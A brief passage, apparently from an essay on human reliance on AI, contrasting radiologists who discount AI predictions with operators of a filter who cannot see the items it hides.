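The radiologists were cautious about the AI's predictions, so they benefited less from the good ones, but the bad ones also did less harm. An operator who distrusts a filter isn't protected in this way, because they still can't see the items it hides.
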